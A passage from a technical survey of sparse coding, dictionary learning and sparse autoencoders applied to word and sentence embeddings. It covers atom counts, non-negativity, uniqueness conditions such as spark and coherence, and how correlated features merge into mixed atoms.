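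The number of atoms is harder to choose. With only 300, the dictionary has no more atoms than the original embedding has dimensions. With one atom per word, each word's vector could be its own atom, with a weight of 1. The reconstruction would be perfect and the code as sparse as possible, but the code wouldn't show what words have in common.

In experiments between these extremes, the best number of dimensions depended on the goal. Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, chose 1,000. With 500, the top words of each dimension had less in common. With 2,000 or more they had more in common, but the codes became much less useful for tasks such as classifying text. Faruqui and colleagues, who cared mainly about such tasks, got their best average score on GloVe with 3,000 atoms.

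Arora and colleagues chose the number of atoms by comparing dictionaries learned from different random starting points, without using a task. A large fraction of the atoms in one dictionary had a close match in another. Merging two dictionaries and removing the duplicates left about 2,000 atoms, roughly as many as each had alone. This shows that the procedure is fairly stable at that size, though a stable atom may not correspond to a real feature.

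Each word can also be allowed too few atoms or too many. If a word may use only one atom, sparse coding becomes ordinary clustering, and "tie" has to be grouped with either clothes or football. If a word may use 300 atoms, any linearly independent set of 300 can rebuild its 300-dimensional vector exactly, as long as negative weights are allowed. The same is true of random noise, so we learn nothing about a word from the fact that it has such a code.

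Arora and colleagues found that five atoms per word worked best, and that varying the number with word frequency brought no improvement. They explain that when a word's atoms are nearly perpendicular, the squares of their weights add up to roughly the squared length of the word's vector, so with many atoms some weights must be small. Small weights are hard to distinguish from chance. Among 2,000 random directions in 300 dimensions, the one closest to a given vector has a cosine of about 0.2 with it and so accounts for about 4 per cent of its squared length. If 25 atoms shared a word's vector equally, each would also account for 4 per cent, and so would fit the word no better than the closest random direction.

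Faruqui and colleagues' codes are hardly sparse by this standard. For GloVe, 91 per cent of the 3,000 weights are zero, which leaves about 270 nonzero weights per word, nearly as many numbers as in the dense vector.

Counting non-zero weights can exaggerate how many atoms matter, because a weight of 0.01 counts as much as a weight of 1. Deng and colleagues propose a measure that divides the sum of the weights by the largest weight. A code with weights 1, 1, 0.02 and 0.02 has four non-zero entries but scores 2.04. On artificial data with a known number of active features, this measure was close to the true number for values below 20, while the plain count was too high.

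They also compared the token embeddings of several small language models with random vectors, using a related measure that includes reconstruction error. This comparison is useful because the method returns a sparse code for any data, including noise. The embeddings were much sparser than the random vectors.

### Three features in a plane, continued

Signed weights cause a different problem. It appears in the earlier example, where the projections of three independent features in a plane correlate at −0.5.

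The three directions add up to zero. If $z$ is one code for a word, adding the same number $t$ to all three weights therefore gives another code for the same vector:

$$D\bigl(z + t\,(1,1,1)\bigr) = Dz + t\,(d_1 + d_2 + d_3) = Dz .$$

If the weights must be non-negative and at most two can be active, the smallest weight must be zero. This happens for only one value of $t$, so the code is unique. We can find it by subtracting the smallest of the three weights from all of them. It has the smallest sum of any non-negative code, so an ℓ1 penalty favours it too.

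| True features | Vector | Projections | Non-negative code |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| (2, 1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The code is exactly right when at least one of the three features is absent. When all three are active, it loses the amount they share. If their activations are equal, the embedding is a zero vector, so no method can recover them.

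If weights could be negative, a sparse method would describe the second word, which has features 1 and 2, as having a negative amount of feature 3. The word's vector equals $-d_3$, so the code (0, 0, −1) reproduces it exactly with one non-zero weight instead of two, and a sparse method would prefer that code.

Suppose each feature is present, with value 1, in 10 per cent of words, independently of the others. All three occur together in only one word in 1,000, and the correlation between two recovered scores is −0.009. If each is present in half the words, one word in eight has all three, and the correlation is −0.07. If each is present in 90 per cent of words, most words have all three, and the correlation rises to 0.37. The code therefore nearly removes the spurious correlation, provided that few features are active at once. (The example also assumes that we know the true directions, which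 a real method has to learn. Guarantees that it will find them need further conditions.)

No linear map can turn 300 coordinates into 1,000 that all vary and are uncorrelated. If a matrix $W$ does the mapping, the covariance matrix of the new coordinates is $W \Sigma W^\top$, which has rank 300 at most, and it would need rank 1,000. In the plane, the three projections always add up to zero, so any two of them determine the third. Sparse methods avoid this limit because they set weights to zero by a nonlinear rule, under which the choice of atoms depends on the word.

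A single direction can represent a concept with two opposite ends, such as size, with positive scores for large and negative scores for small. If the weights must be non-negative, the code needs a separate atom for each end, so a word's size score has to combine at least two weights.

Requiring non-negative weights may change little in practice. When Arora and colleagues allowed negative weights, most still came out non-negative. They suggest that the topics a word appears in explain its use better than the topics it doesn't appear in. Subramanian and colleagues similarly argue that people describe things by the features they have. For example, people describe Pittsburgh by its bridges and erratic weather, and don't mention that it lacks the Statue of Liberty.

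### Alternating between atoms and codes

The objective is hard to minimise over the dictionary and the codes at the same time, but it is much easier to improve one while the other stays fixed. Arora and colleagues used k-SVD, a standard algorithm that alternates between the two, on their own 300-dimensional embedding, trained on 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia text. They report similar results for GloVe and word2vec.

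The algorithm starts with a provisional dictionary. It first keeps the atoms fixed and looks for a good code of at most five atoms for each word, typically by choosing the atom that fits best, then the one that best fits what remains, and so on. It then keeps each word's choice of atoms fixed and adjusts each atom and its weights to fit the words that use it. It repeats these two steps until the error stops falling. Because many words share each atom, an atom tends to represent something those words have in common.

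An atom is a vector in the same space as the words, so the words nearest to it indicate its meaning. Arora and colleagues list the nearest words for each of the five atoms of "tie".

| Some of the nearest words | Likely sense |
|---|---|
| trousers, blouse, waistcoat | item of clothing |
| season, teams, winning | sports competition |
| scoreline, goalless, equaliser | drawn match |
| wires, cables, wiring | connecting or fastening |
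| operatic, soprano, mezzo | none |

The opera atom is a mistake, and the researchers note that the last one or two of the five atoms are often wrong. Two of the others divide sport into competitions and results, so the atoms don't match dictionary senses one to one. English also has far more word senses than the 2,000 atoms can represent separately. The researchers discarded about 100 atoms that seemed to have no meaning, either because they appeared in the representations of a very large number of words or because no word lay close to them.

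A test of how well the atoms identify senses used 200 ambiguous words, with eight related words describing each of their 704 senses. For each ambiguous word, the method was given 20 candidate senses, including some from other words, and had to pick out the true ones. When it picked four, 65 per cent of its choices were right, and it found 75 per cent of the true senses. Graduate students who were not native speakers of English did about as well. The method used the word's own vector as well as its atoms, so the atoms alone would probably have done worse.

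Faruqui and colleagues also learn the atoms and codes from existing embeddings, but they use the ℓ1 penalty and update both with small gradient steps. Ordinary gradient steps produce many tiny weights and few exact zeros, so their algorithm keeps a running average of the gradient for each weight and sets the weight to zero whenever that average is no larger than $\lambda$ in absolute value.

On seven tasks, GloVe's average score rose from 76.2 with dense vectors to 79.4 with sparse ones. A non-negative sparse version still averaged 78.7 after every non-zero weight was replaced with 1, so most of the information useful for these tasks must lie in which atoms have non-zero weights for a word, rather than in the size of those weights. The improvement over dense vectors is weaker evidence that the concepts have separated, because most of the tasks train a simple classifier, which may do better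 just because it has 3,000 inputs instead of 300.

### Factorising co-occurrence data

A sparse code can also be learned from co-occurrence data instead of a finished embedding. Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell introduced one such method, non-negative sparse embeddings, in 2012. Faruqui and colleagues and Subramanian and colleagues cite it as a forerunner of their methods. The input is a table with a row of co-occurrence statistics for each word. The method approximates each row as a sum of a few patterns from a shared set, with non-negative weights. The patterns serve as the atoms, and the weights are the word's sparse code.

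Suppose four columns count how often a word appears near "goal", "team", "shirt" and "wear".

| Word | Counts | Non-negative patterns | Average and contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| striker | 5, 5, 0, 0 | 5 sport, 0 clothing | 2.5, 2.5 |
| blouse | 0, 0, 5, 5 | 0 sport, 5 clothing | 2.5, −2.5 |
| tie | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 2 sport, 3 clothing | 2.5, −0.5 |

The third column uses the patterns (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), and the fourth uses (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1). Both pairs describe the counts exactly. In the fourth column, "tie" appears to have little to do with either topic because its sporting and clothing uses nearly cancel. With non-negative weights, one use can't cancel another, so both remain visible.

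A method that works from the counts without first compressing them could preserve distinctions that a 300-dimensional embedding blurs. The available evidence doesn't show this advantage. When Arora and colleagues repeated their sense test with vectors from Murphy and colleagues' method, precision fell by 25 percentage points and recall by 28. But Arora and colleagues designed their procedure for dense embeddings, so the comparison wasn't neutral.

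### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to produce the codes directly. Its encoder multiplies the input by a matrix, adds an offset to each result and applies a non-linear function, which gives one number per hidden unit. Its decoder multiplies these numbers by a second matrix to rebuild the input. The hidden units' activations are the sparse code, and the decoder's vectors for the units are the atoms.

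Subramanian and colleagues trained such a network, SPINE, on 300-dimensional GloVe vectors for 15,000 common words. It has 1,000 hidden units, and each activation is limited to the range from 0 to 1. They add random noise to the inputs during training, which made the codes 6 per cent sparser for a similar reconstruction error. The loss has three parts:

$$\text{reconstruction error} \;+\; \sum_h \max(0,\, \bar z_h - 0.15)^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{V}\sum_{w}\sum_{h} z_{wh}(1 - z_{wh}) .$$

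Here $z_{wh}$ is the activation of unit $h$ for word $w$, and $\bar z_h$ is that unit's average over all the words. The second term penalises any unit whose average exceeds 0.15. That alone doesn't make the codes sparse, since a unit could respond to every word at 0.15. The third term penalises this because $z(1-z)$ is zero only at 0 and 1, so it pushes each activation towards one or the other. Adding it made the GloVe codes 22 per cent sparser at a comparable reconstruction error.

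SPINE doesn't use an ℓ1 penalty, partly because ℓ1 ignores how activity is distributed across units. For a fixed total activity, the ℓ1 penalty is the same whether two units each respond to half of the words or one responds to all of them and the other to none. SPINE's second term penalises a unit that responds to every word. In SPINE's experiments, ℓ1 also produced coherent dimensions only when $\lambda$ was so large that the reconstruction was poor.

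SPINE's codes are less sparse than those of Arora and colleagues. With an average activation of 0.15 across 1,000 units, a typical word can have 150 fully active units. The loss also doesn't limit the length of the atoms, so in principle the network could keep both penalties small by making all activations tiny and the atoms correspondingly long. Training evidently didn't produce this solution.

Most recent work on text embeddings uses a simpler rule, top-k, which keeps the $k$ largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) chose it in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* because it fixes the number of active units and avoids shrinkage. They rescale the atoms to length one after every training step.

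With top-k, a unit that never ranks among the $k$ largest has no effect on the output, so training doesn't change it and it stays unused. O'Neill and colleagues therefore add a second, smaller task that trains the unused units to reconstruct whatever the active ones missed. None of their networks had unused units at the end of training.

Once trained, an autoencoder is much faster than sparse coding, because it encodes a new vector in one pass instead of searching for the best code, but it is less accurate. In the plane, suppose the encoder computes the three projections and replaces negative values with zero. A word with only the first feature gets (1, 0, 0), which is correct, but a word with the first two gets (0.5, 0.5, 0), which has the right atoms at half their proper weights. Doubling the encoder's output would correct the second code but make the first one wrong. No choice of encoder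 weights and offsets gets every word with one or two features right, although sparse coding's search does.

### Atoms that are words

All the dictionaries described so far consist of learned vectors, whose meanings someone has to work out afterwards. *Word Equations* (Templeton, 2021) instead uses the vectors of 3,000 English words as atoms and learns only the weights, so each dimension has a name from the start.

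Templeton chose the atoms from about 11,000 common nouns, verbs and adjectives, preferring words similar to many others but different from the atoms already chosen. In early experiments each atom also carried some grammatical information, so Templeton added 11 grammatical vectors, such as the average vector of all nouns and the average difference between singular and plural. A word's vector is first projected onto these 11 vectors, which are perpendicular to each other. An ℓ1 method then rebuilds the remainder from the word atoms, with positive or negative weights.

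Templeton applied this to 300-dimensional fastText vectors, another kind of dense embedding, and gives the complete code for "carbon". Leaving out the grammatical part, it is

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{carbon} \approx{} & 0.79\ \text{nitrogen} + 0.30\ \text{fossil} + 0.13\ \text{wood} \\
& + 0.11\ \text{global} + 0.10\ \text{atoms} + 0.092\ \text{aluminum} \\
& + 0.073\ \text{greenhouse} + 0.046\ \text{forestry} + 0.017\ \text{sink} .
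\end{aligned}$$

The code combines chemistry ("nitrogen", "atoms") with fuel and climate ("fossil", "greenhouse"), and "sink" presumably comes from the phrase "carbon sink". The nine weights add up to 2.1 times the largest, so two atoms account for most of the total weight. The grammatical part includes −0.38 for capitalisation, as expected for a word usually written in lower case. It also includes −0.21 for nouns, which is strange because "carbon" is a noun.

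Some codes are less sensible. The code for "tornado" consists mainly of "hurricane" and "typhoon", but it also has positive weights on "tractor" and "tape" and a negative weight on "opium".

A named dimension may still measure more than one feature. The atom "nitrogen" is an ordinary dense vector that mixes everything the embedding stores about nitrogen, perhaps both chemistry and fertiliser. The atom "sink" may also include the kitchen fitting. The method rewrites one mixture as a sum of others, which makes a word's vector easier to interpret but may leave the features as mixed as before.

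In the main setting, each word has about 20 non-zero weights, including the grammatical ones. Templeton found that the fixed dictionary rebuilt the vectors only slightly less accurately than a learned one with the same sparsity. The two dictionaries differed much more on analogies such as king − man + woman = queen.

| Representation | Non-zero numbers per word | Analogies correct |
|---|---|---|
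| Original dense vectors | 300 | 88% |
| Sparse codes | 127 | 50% |
| Dense vectors rebuilt from those codes | 300 | 83% |
| Sparse codes | 20 | 20% |
| Dense vectors rebuilt from those codes | 300 | 33% |

Vectors rebuilt from codes with 127 weights still score 83 per cent on analogies, so most of the information needed is still there, but differences between the codes no longer capture it well. One reason is that similar words can get very different codes. If one word uses the atom "hurricane" and a similar word uses "typhoon", their codes share nothing, even though the two atoms are close in the dense space. At 20 weights, much of the information is lost. A size direction rebuilt from sparse codes could degrade in the same way.

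### Sparse codes for modern text embeddings

Modern embedding models turn a whole sentence or document into a dense vector, which raises the same problem as a word vector on a larger scale. O'Neill and colleagues embedded the abstracts of 272,000 astrophysics papers and 153,000 computer science papers with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which gives 1,536 numbers per text. They then trained top-k autoencoders on each collection's embeddings.

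Reconstruction error is given here as a percentage of the error from always predicting the average embedding, so 0 per cent is perfect and 100 per cent is no better than predicting the average. For the astrophysics abstracts, the error varied with the two main settings as follows.

| Active units per abstract | Error with 3,072 atoms | Error with 12,288 atoms |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22.6% | 19.6% |
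| 32 | 18.2% | 15.2% |
| 64 | 14.2% | 11.5% |
| 128 | 11.1% | 9.4% |

Doubling the number of active units reduced the error more than quadrupling the number of atoms did, so in this range, making the code more accurate mostly means making it less sparse. The error was proportional to the number of atoms raised to a power between −0.12 and −0.18. If that trend continued, halving the error by adding atoms alone would take roughly 50 to 300 times as many.

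Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a similar network on 1,024-dimensional embeddings of 3.8 million Wikipedia sentences from the E5 model. With 12,288 atoms, 32 of them active at a time, it explained 92.6 per cent of the variance, leaving an error of 7.4 per cent. With a third as many atoms, it still explained 91.4 per cent. O'Neill and colleagues had twice the 7.4 per cent error with the same number of atoms and active units, but they used a different embedding model and worked with abstracts, which usually cover more topics than a single sentence.

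The average cosine between atoms in the 12,288-atom dictionary was 0.04. Random directions in 1,024 dimensions would average zero, or 0.025 if we ignore the signs, so the atoms are nearly perpendicular on average but overlap slightly more than random ones. An atom can still have more than one meaning despite this low average. For example, one unit responded to Ajax the football club, Ajax the warship and Ajax the Greek hero.

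Both groups used the codes to change search results. Setting a unit to zero and rebuilding the vector subtracts that unit's atom, multiplied by its weight, from the query. Shin and Kim searched for a sentence about updated safety guidelines for machinery operators and set a unit for industrial safety to zero. The top result fell to ninth place, and sentences about changes in regulations moved up. This single example shows that the unit affects the search, but it doesn't show that the unit affects only safety.

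Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, build sparse document vectors from a language model's hidden states instead of from a dense text embedding. They run each document through Llama 3.3 70B and apply an existing autoencoder with 65,536 units to the hidden state at every token. The document's score on each unit is that unit's highest activation across all tokens. A short mention of a topic can therefore count as much as a long discussion, which helps when searching for every document that mentions the topic. Most units also come with a description. Because the vectors replace a dense embedding rather than decompose it, they can't show which features overlap in GloVe or any other embedding that someone already uses.

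## When a sparse code recovers the underlying features

Sparse methods return a code even for random vectors, so the weights in a code may not measure real features. Suppose that word vectors really are sums $x = Dz$ with few active features. Mathematicians have found conditions under which a vector has only one sparse code when the dictionary $D$ is known, and conditions under which $D$ can be learned from the vectors alone. Word embeddings meet these conditions only in part.

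### One code per word when the dictionary is known

Suppose two different codes, $z$ and $z'$, each have at most $k$ non-zero weights and give the same vector. Then $D(z - z') = 0$, so some set of at most $2k$ atoms is linearly dependent. If no such set exists, a vector has at most one code with $k$ or fewer non-zero weights. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) states this using the "spark" of a dictionary, the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent. If a code has fewer non-zero weights than half the spark, it is the sparsest possible code for its vector.

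The three atoms in the plane have a spark of 3, so this guarantee covers only words with one active feature. It therefore doesn't rule out the second code, $-d_3$, that the word with features 1 and 2 had when weights were signed. Random directions in 300 dimensions have a spark of 301, so the guarantee covers words with up to 150 active features. The codes of Faruqui and colleagues exceed even this limit, with about 270 non-zero weights per word. Finding the spark of a given dictionary requires searching through sets of atoms, which is impractical for 2,000 atoms.

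The coherence $\mu$, the largest absolute cosine between any two atoms, is much easier to compute, and it sets a minimum for the spark. Suppose $c_1 d_1 + \dots + c_p d_p = 0$, with the atoms numbered so that $c_1$ is the largest coefficient in absolute value. Taking the dot product with $d_1$ gives

$$|c_1| = \Bigl|\sum_{j=2}^{p} c_j\,(d_1 \cdot d_j)\Bigr| \le (p-1)\,\mu\,|c_1| ,$$

so $p$ must be at least $1 + 1/\mu$. The code is therefore unique if

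$$k < \tfrac12\Bigl(1 + \frac1\mu\Bigr) .$$

| Largest cosine between atoms | Active features covered |
|---|---|
| 0.053, the minimum for 2,000 atoms in 300 dimensions (Welch's bound) | 9 |
| 0.11 | 5 |
| 0.28, typical of 2,000 random directions | 2 |
| 0.5, which related concepts can reach | 1 |

The guarantee covers the five atoms per word that Arora and colleagues used only if no two atoms in the dictionary have a cosine above 0.11. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) notes that the coherence of a large dictionary can't fall below about one over the square root of the number of dimensions, so doubling the number of atoms per word that the guarantee covers takes about four times as many dimensions.

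The same condition ensures that practical methods find the right code. Bruckstein and colleagues prove this for the ℓ1 method and for the greedy method, which adds one atom at a time. Suppose $\mu = 0.2$ and a word has two active features of strength 1. The projection on a correct atom is at least 0.8, since the other feature can lower it by at most 0.2, and the projection on a wrong atom is at most 0.4, so the greedy method picks a correct atom. With three active features, both limits are 0.6, so the guarantee no longer holds.

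These numbers describe the worst case. A single pair of atoms determines $\mu$, so if the atoms for size and danger have a cosine of 0.5, the guarantee drops to one active feature even for words that involve neither. The calculation also assumes that all the overlaps are as large as $\mu$ and that their effects add up, though they usually partly cancel. *Where is Randomness Needed to Break the Square-Root Bottleneck?* (2010) shows that, for suitable dictionaries in which the active atoms are partly chosen at random, the limit on active features grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions divided by a logarithm, rather than the square root of the number of dimensions. *Average Case Analysis of Multichannel Sparse Recovery Using Convex Relaxation* (2009) finds a similar improvement when several vectors share the same active atoms.

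Related features tend to occur in the same words, and their atoms tend to overlap, so their interference adds up more often than it would if each word's active features were chosen at random. Word embeddings therefore probably fall somewhere between the worst case and the random case.

### Learning the dictionary from the words

No method can recover the order of the atoms or their lengths, because the weights can make up for any renumbering or rescaling. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove that everything else can be determined under two conditions. First, no two codes with at most $k$ active features may give the same vector. Second, the data must contain enough examples of every combination of $k$ features, with varied weights. If another dictionary $B$ of the same size also gives every word $w$ a code $z'_w$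 with at most $k$ non-zero weights, then

$$D = BPS \quad\text{and}\quad z'_w = PS\,z_w ,$$

where $P$ reorders the atoms and $S$ rescales them.

The case of two active features per word shows why this works. Words with the features size and danger lie in the plane spanned by those two atoms, and words with size and wetness lie in another plane. The two planes meet in a line along the size atom. $B$ can describe every plane with two atoms, and use no more atoms in total than the true dictionary, only if it has an atom on each such line.

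The theorem guarantees recovery only with far more data than any vocabulary contains. One version needs $k+1$ random examples of each combination of $k$ features. With 2,000 features, that is about six million words for $k = 2$ and 1.6 quadrillion for $k = 5$. Much less data may be enough in practice.

*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) relaxes the requirement that every combination occurs. For example, it is enough that, for each feature, the combinations containing it have only that feature in common. If the features form a ring and each occurs only with its two neighbours, feature 2 appears in the pairs {1, 2} and {2, 3}, which share nothing else. (The theorem still requires about two million examples of each pair when there are 2,000 features.) But if danger and size always occurred together, the data would reveal the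 plane of their two atoms but not the atoms themselves.

Garfinkle and Hillar also allow for noise and for a learned dictionary with more atoms than there are features. If 2,000 features form such a ring and the learned dictionary has 2,100 atoms, it contains at least 1,900 of the true atoms, with an error proportional to the noise. The noise has to be small. If two perpendicular features never occur together and the permitted error is 0.71 of an atom's length, one atom halfway between them can represent both.

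### The assumption that sparsity supplies

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can learn a disentangled representation from unlabelled data without further assumptions. For any set of independent features with a probability density, infinitely many other sets mix all of the originals and produce exactly the same data. This well-known result seems to rule out recovering the underlying features with a sparse code.

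The simplest example of features that can't be identified from the data alone is two independent, normally distributed features with equal variance. Their scaled sum and difference, $(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(z_1-z_2)/\sqrt2$, are also independent and normal. The cloud of data points is round, so both pairs of axes fit it equally well.

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven image data sets, using six methods meant to produce disentangled representations. The random starting point and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels.

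Sparsity distinguishes the two sets of axes. Suppose each feature is active in 5 per cent of words, independently of the other. Most words with an active feature then lie on one of the two axes, and the cloud looks like a cross. Describing 100 words takes about 10 non-zero weights on the true axes and nearly 20 on axes rotated by 45 degrees, so a sparse method favours the true ones. The theorem doesn't directly apply here, because a feature that is exactly zero for most words has no probability density. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) acknowledges more generally that the theorem ignores structure in real data, and that this structure may favour the right solution.

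Locatello and colleagues stress that both the method and the data must satisfy the assumption. The penalty or limit on active atoms builds sparsity into the method, but it can't make the features of language sparse.

Sparse autoencoders make further assumptions. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, show that an encoder with a ReLU works best if a flat boundary can separate each concept from the others. A top-k encoder assumes that every concept needs the same number of dimensions. In their experiments, autoencoders missed concepts that broke these assumptions. A single atom can't represent the circle of months, which needs two dimensions.

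### From linear features to interpretable codes

*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these results into a three-step argument that sparse coding can recover meaningful features from neural networks. The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (2026), keeps the same three steps.

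1. A network trained to classify its inputs represents the underlying features linearly, so its vectors have the form $x = Dz$. This is the identifiability step.
2. If the features are sparse, compressed sensing theory says that $z$ can be recovered from $x$, even with more features than dimensions.
3. True features are easier for people to interpret than mixtures of them, so tests with people can show whether the recovery worked.

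The theorem behind the first step applies to networks that reach the lowest possible classification loss on a particular kind of data, but GloVe isn't a classifier. The theorem also assumes as many dimensions as features, while the second step matters because there are more features than dimensions. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge this gap. For word embeddings, Arora and colleagues' experiments with artificial ambiguous words are better evidence of linearity.

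For language models, *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the first step with a different theory. It shows that, under certain conditions, a model trained to predict the next token represents a text approximately as a linear mixture of the logarithms of concept probabilities. The theory allows concepts to depend on each other, which is more realistic. But a penalty that pushes these log-probabilities towards zero would favour the wrong codes, because a concept that is certainly present has a log-probability of zero, while one that is almost certainly absent has a large negative value. The method therefore applies the penalty to the probabilities instead.

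The second step needs roughly

$$d > C\,k \log(m/k)$$

dimensions for $m$ features, of which $k$ are active, where $C$ is a constant. With 2,000 features in 300 dimensions, this allows about 100 active features per word if $C = 1$ and 37 if $C = 2$. Both are far above the 9 that coherence can guarantee. However, the result assumes that the dictionary is known, and Klindt and colleagues rely on Hillar and Sommer's theorem for learning it. They also note that standard sparse autoencoders fall short of what this theory allows.

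Whether words have few active features depends on what counts as a feature. Being about cars is a sparse feature, since it applies to few words. Size is a scale on which every animal, city and piece of furniture has a value. A sparse code with one atom for large things and another for small ones could give most things a coefficient of zero on both. It would record that elephants are large and mice are small, but lose the difference in size between a sheep and a goat. The concepts that researchers study with semantic projection are often scales like size, for which the assumption of sparsity is least convincing.

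The third step replaces the missing true features with human judgement. In the word intrusion task, for example, people see several words that score high on one dimension, plus an unrelated word, and try to spot the odd one out. Klindt and colleagues point out that the answer can depend on context. Among "apple", "orange" and "android", the odd one out is "android" if the topic is fruit and "orange" if it is operating systems.

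A more serious problem is that an atom can pass the test while mixing two correlated concepts, such as size and danger. Its top words might be "shark", "crocodile" and "tiger", and people would easily spot "teapot" among them.

### How features that occur together merge

Sparse methods can favor such mixed atoms. In a simple example, "large" and "dangerous" are yes-or-no features with perpendicular directions of length one. Of 100 words, 90 have both features, 5 are only large and 5 are only dangerous. With $\lambda = 0.4$ and non-negative weights, the best codes for each dictionary give the following totals for the ℓ1 objective.

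| Atoms in the dictionary | Cost for 100 words, 90 with both features | Cost for 1,000 words, features independent |
|---|---|---|
| "Large" and "dangerous" | 68.4 | 72.0 |
| One merged atom halfway between them | 54.7 | 139.0 |
| The merged atom and "large" | 52.8 | 104.5 |

In the last column, where each feature is present in 10 per cent of words, the true atoms clearly give the lowest loss. When the features usually occur together, the merged atom alone gives a lower loss than the separate atoms. A word with both features has a loss of 0.72 with separate atoms, because two weights add to the penalty, and 0.53 with the merged atom. The few words that the merged atom doesn't fit add too little error to outweigh this difference.

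This can happen even when the features are not almost inseparable. At this value of $\lambda$, a dictionary with the merged atom and "large" has a lower loss than one with the two true atoms once about two thirds of the dangerous words are also large. The dictionary can still represent "manatee" with the "large" atom, but it has only the merged atom for "wasp", which is dangerous and small, so the reconstructed vector for "wasp" contains equal amounts of "large" and "dangerous".

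A sparse method is therefore most likely to merge concepts whose scores correlate in a dense embedding because of real usage. The embedding may have merged them already, as the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues did when they had too few dimensions. If GloVe has merged two concepts, no sparse method can recover them separately from its vectors.

### Tests of atomic features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) ask when sparsity favors separate features over a combined one. In their example, someone who looks out of the window every day at a tree beside a sidewalk could save effort by using the single word "sidewalktree". But describing a tree on its own would then take two words, "nosidewalk" and "sidewalktree", so separate words for the tree and the sidewalk become more useful once each appears often enough without the other.

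If a language model's vectors are sparse sums of a fixed set of "atomic" features, and every combination of up to $K$ features occurs in sufficient variety, then any smaller dictionary that reproduces all the vectors exactly must provably use at least twice as many atoms for some inputs.

Real dictionaries are usually too small to contain every feature, and they reproduce the vectors only approximately. For such dictionaries, Peng and colleagues prove what they call the recovery principle. A dictionary with $m$ atoms recovers a feature if the feature is common enough compared with the combined frequency of all the features ranked below the $m$-th. This requires a suitable limit on the number of active atoms. Each feature must also appear reasonably often without each other feature, a condition that fails in the example of 90 words with both features. The guarantee is weak because, if a feature's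 frequency falls with the square of its rank, the guaranteed number of recovered features grows only with the square root of $m$, although the dictionaries recovered many more in simulations.

A separate theorem covers hierarchies, in which a specific feature such as "dog" never appears without a general one such as "pet". A large enough dictionary can still learn when each feature is active, but the directions remain partly undetermined. One can subtract half of the "pet" atom from the "dog" atom and add half of the dog weight to the pet weight without changing any vector or the number of active atoms. If the two atoms were perpendicular, this changes their cosine from 0 to −0.45. The cosine between a general atom and a specific one therefore doesn't reliably show how the concepts are related.

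Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two text-embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. They trained top-k autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 atoms on the embeddings of 90 million texts, and counted two atoms as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

- About 70 per cent of the atoms in the dictionaries of size 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary.
- Between 26 and 59 per cent of atoms had a match in a dictionary trained on different texts. For principal components, the proportion was at most 15 per cent, with a median of 1 per cent.
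- In hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species, dictionaries with 65,000 or 131,000 atoms were best at recovering the features at every level.

Stability across different texts is the strongest of these results, because a merged atom that reflects a correlation specific to one collection would be less likely to appear in another. But if large things are also dangerous in both collections, both dictionaries may still contain an atom that mixes size and danger.

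The experiments also show how mixtures can separate as a dictionary grows. Peng and colleagues call a mixed atom a "molecule". A dictionary with room for only one atom represents pets, dogs and cats as a single mixture. With room for two, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and no atom is active for all pets. With three, each feature can have its own atom. They saw the same pattern for words beginning with "a", where a general atom for the letter appeared in the smallest dictionary, disappeared in medium-sized ones and returned in the largest. It didn't disappear when they allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active atoms as the largest ones, so the main cause seems to have been too strict a limit on active atoms.

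Related atoms also overlapped less in the larger dictionary. For atoms that represent two-letter beginnings such as "ab" and "ap", and for similar atoms, the median cosine fell from 0.144 with 32,000 atoms to 0.008 with 131,000. This suggests that part of the overlap came from a general feature that each of the smaller dictionary's atoms had absorbed.

In *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) propose another theory of atoms. They measure angles with the inner product $a^\top (DD^\top)^{-1} b$, which matches the inner product used in whitening if the features are uncorrelated with equal variance, and they require atoms to be sparse and nearly perpendicular under it. Their autoencoders, in which each unit has its own threshold, explained 99.9 per cent of the variance in the hidden states of three language models. The atoms scored 99.8 per cent on a stability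 measure based on compressed sensing, which reflects whether different combinations of atoms can be told apart, while the features of earlier autoencoders scored 68.2 per cent.

Hu and colleagues succeeded only when the number of atoms grew with the amount of data. Their near-perfect reconstruction is less impressive for that reason, since a dictionary with one atom per input also reconstructs everything. But they report that their atoms are more consistent in meaning than earlier features, which such a dictionary wouldn't explain.

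Both studies could collect as many vectors as they needed by running more text through a model, but a word embedding has only one vector per word. A vocabulary of 400,000 words would give a dictionary of 131,072 atoms only about three words per atom. Large dictionaries are therefore much less likely to separate two concepts in GloVe, where only a handful of words may have one without the other.

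## Concept correlations before and after the sparse transformation

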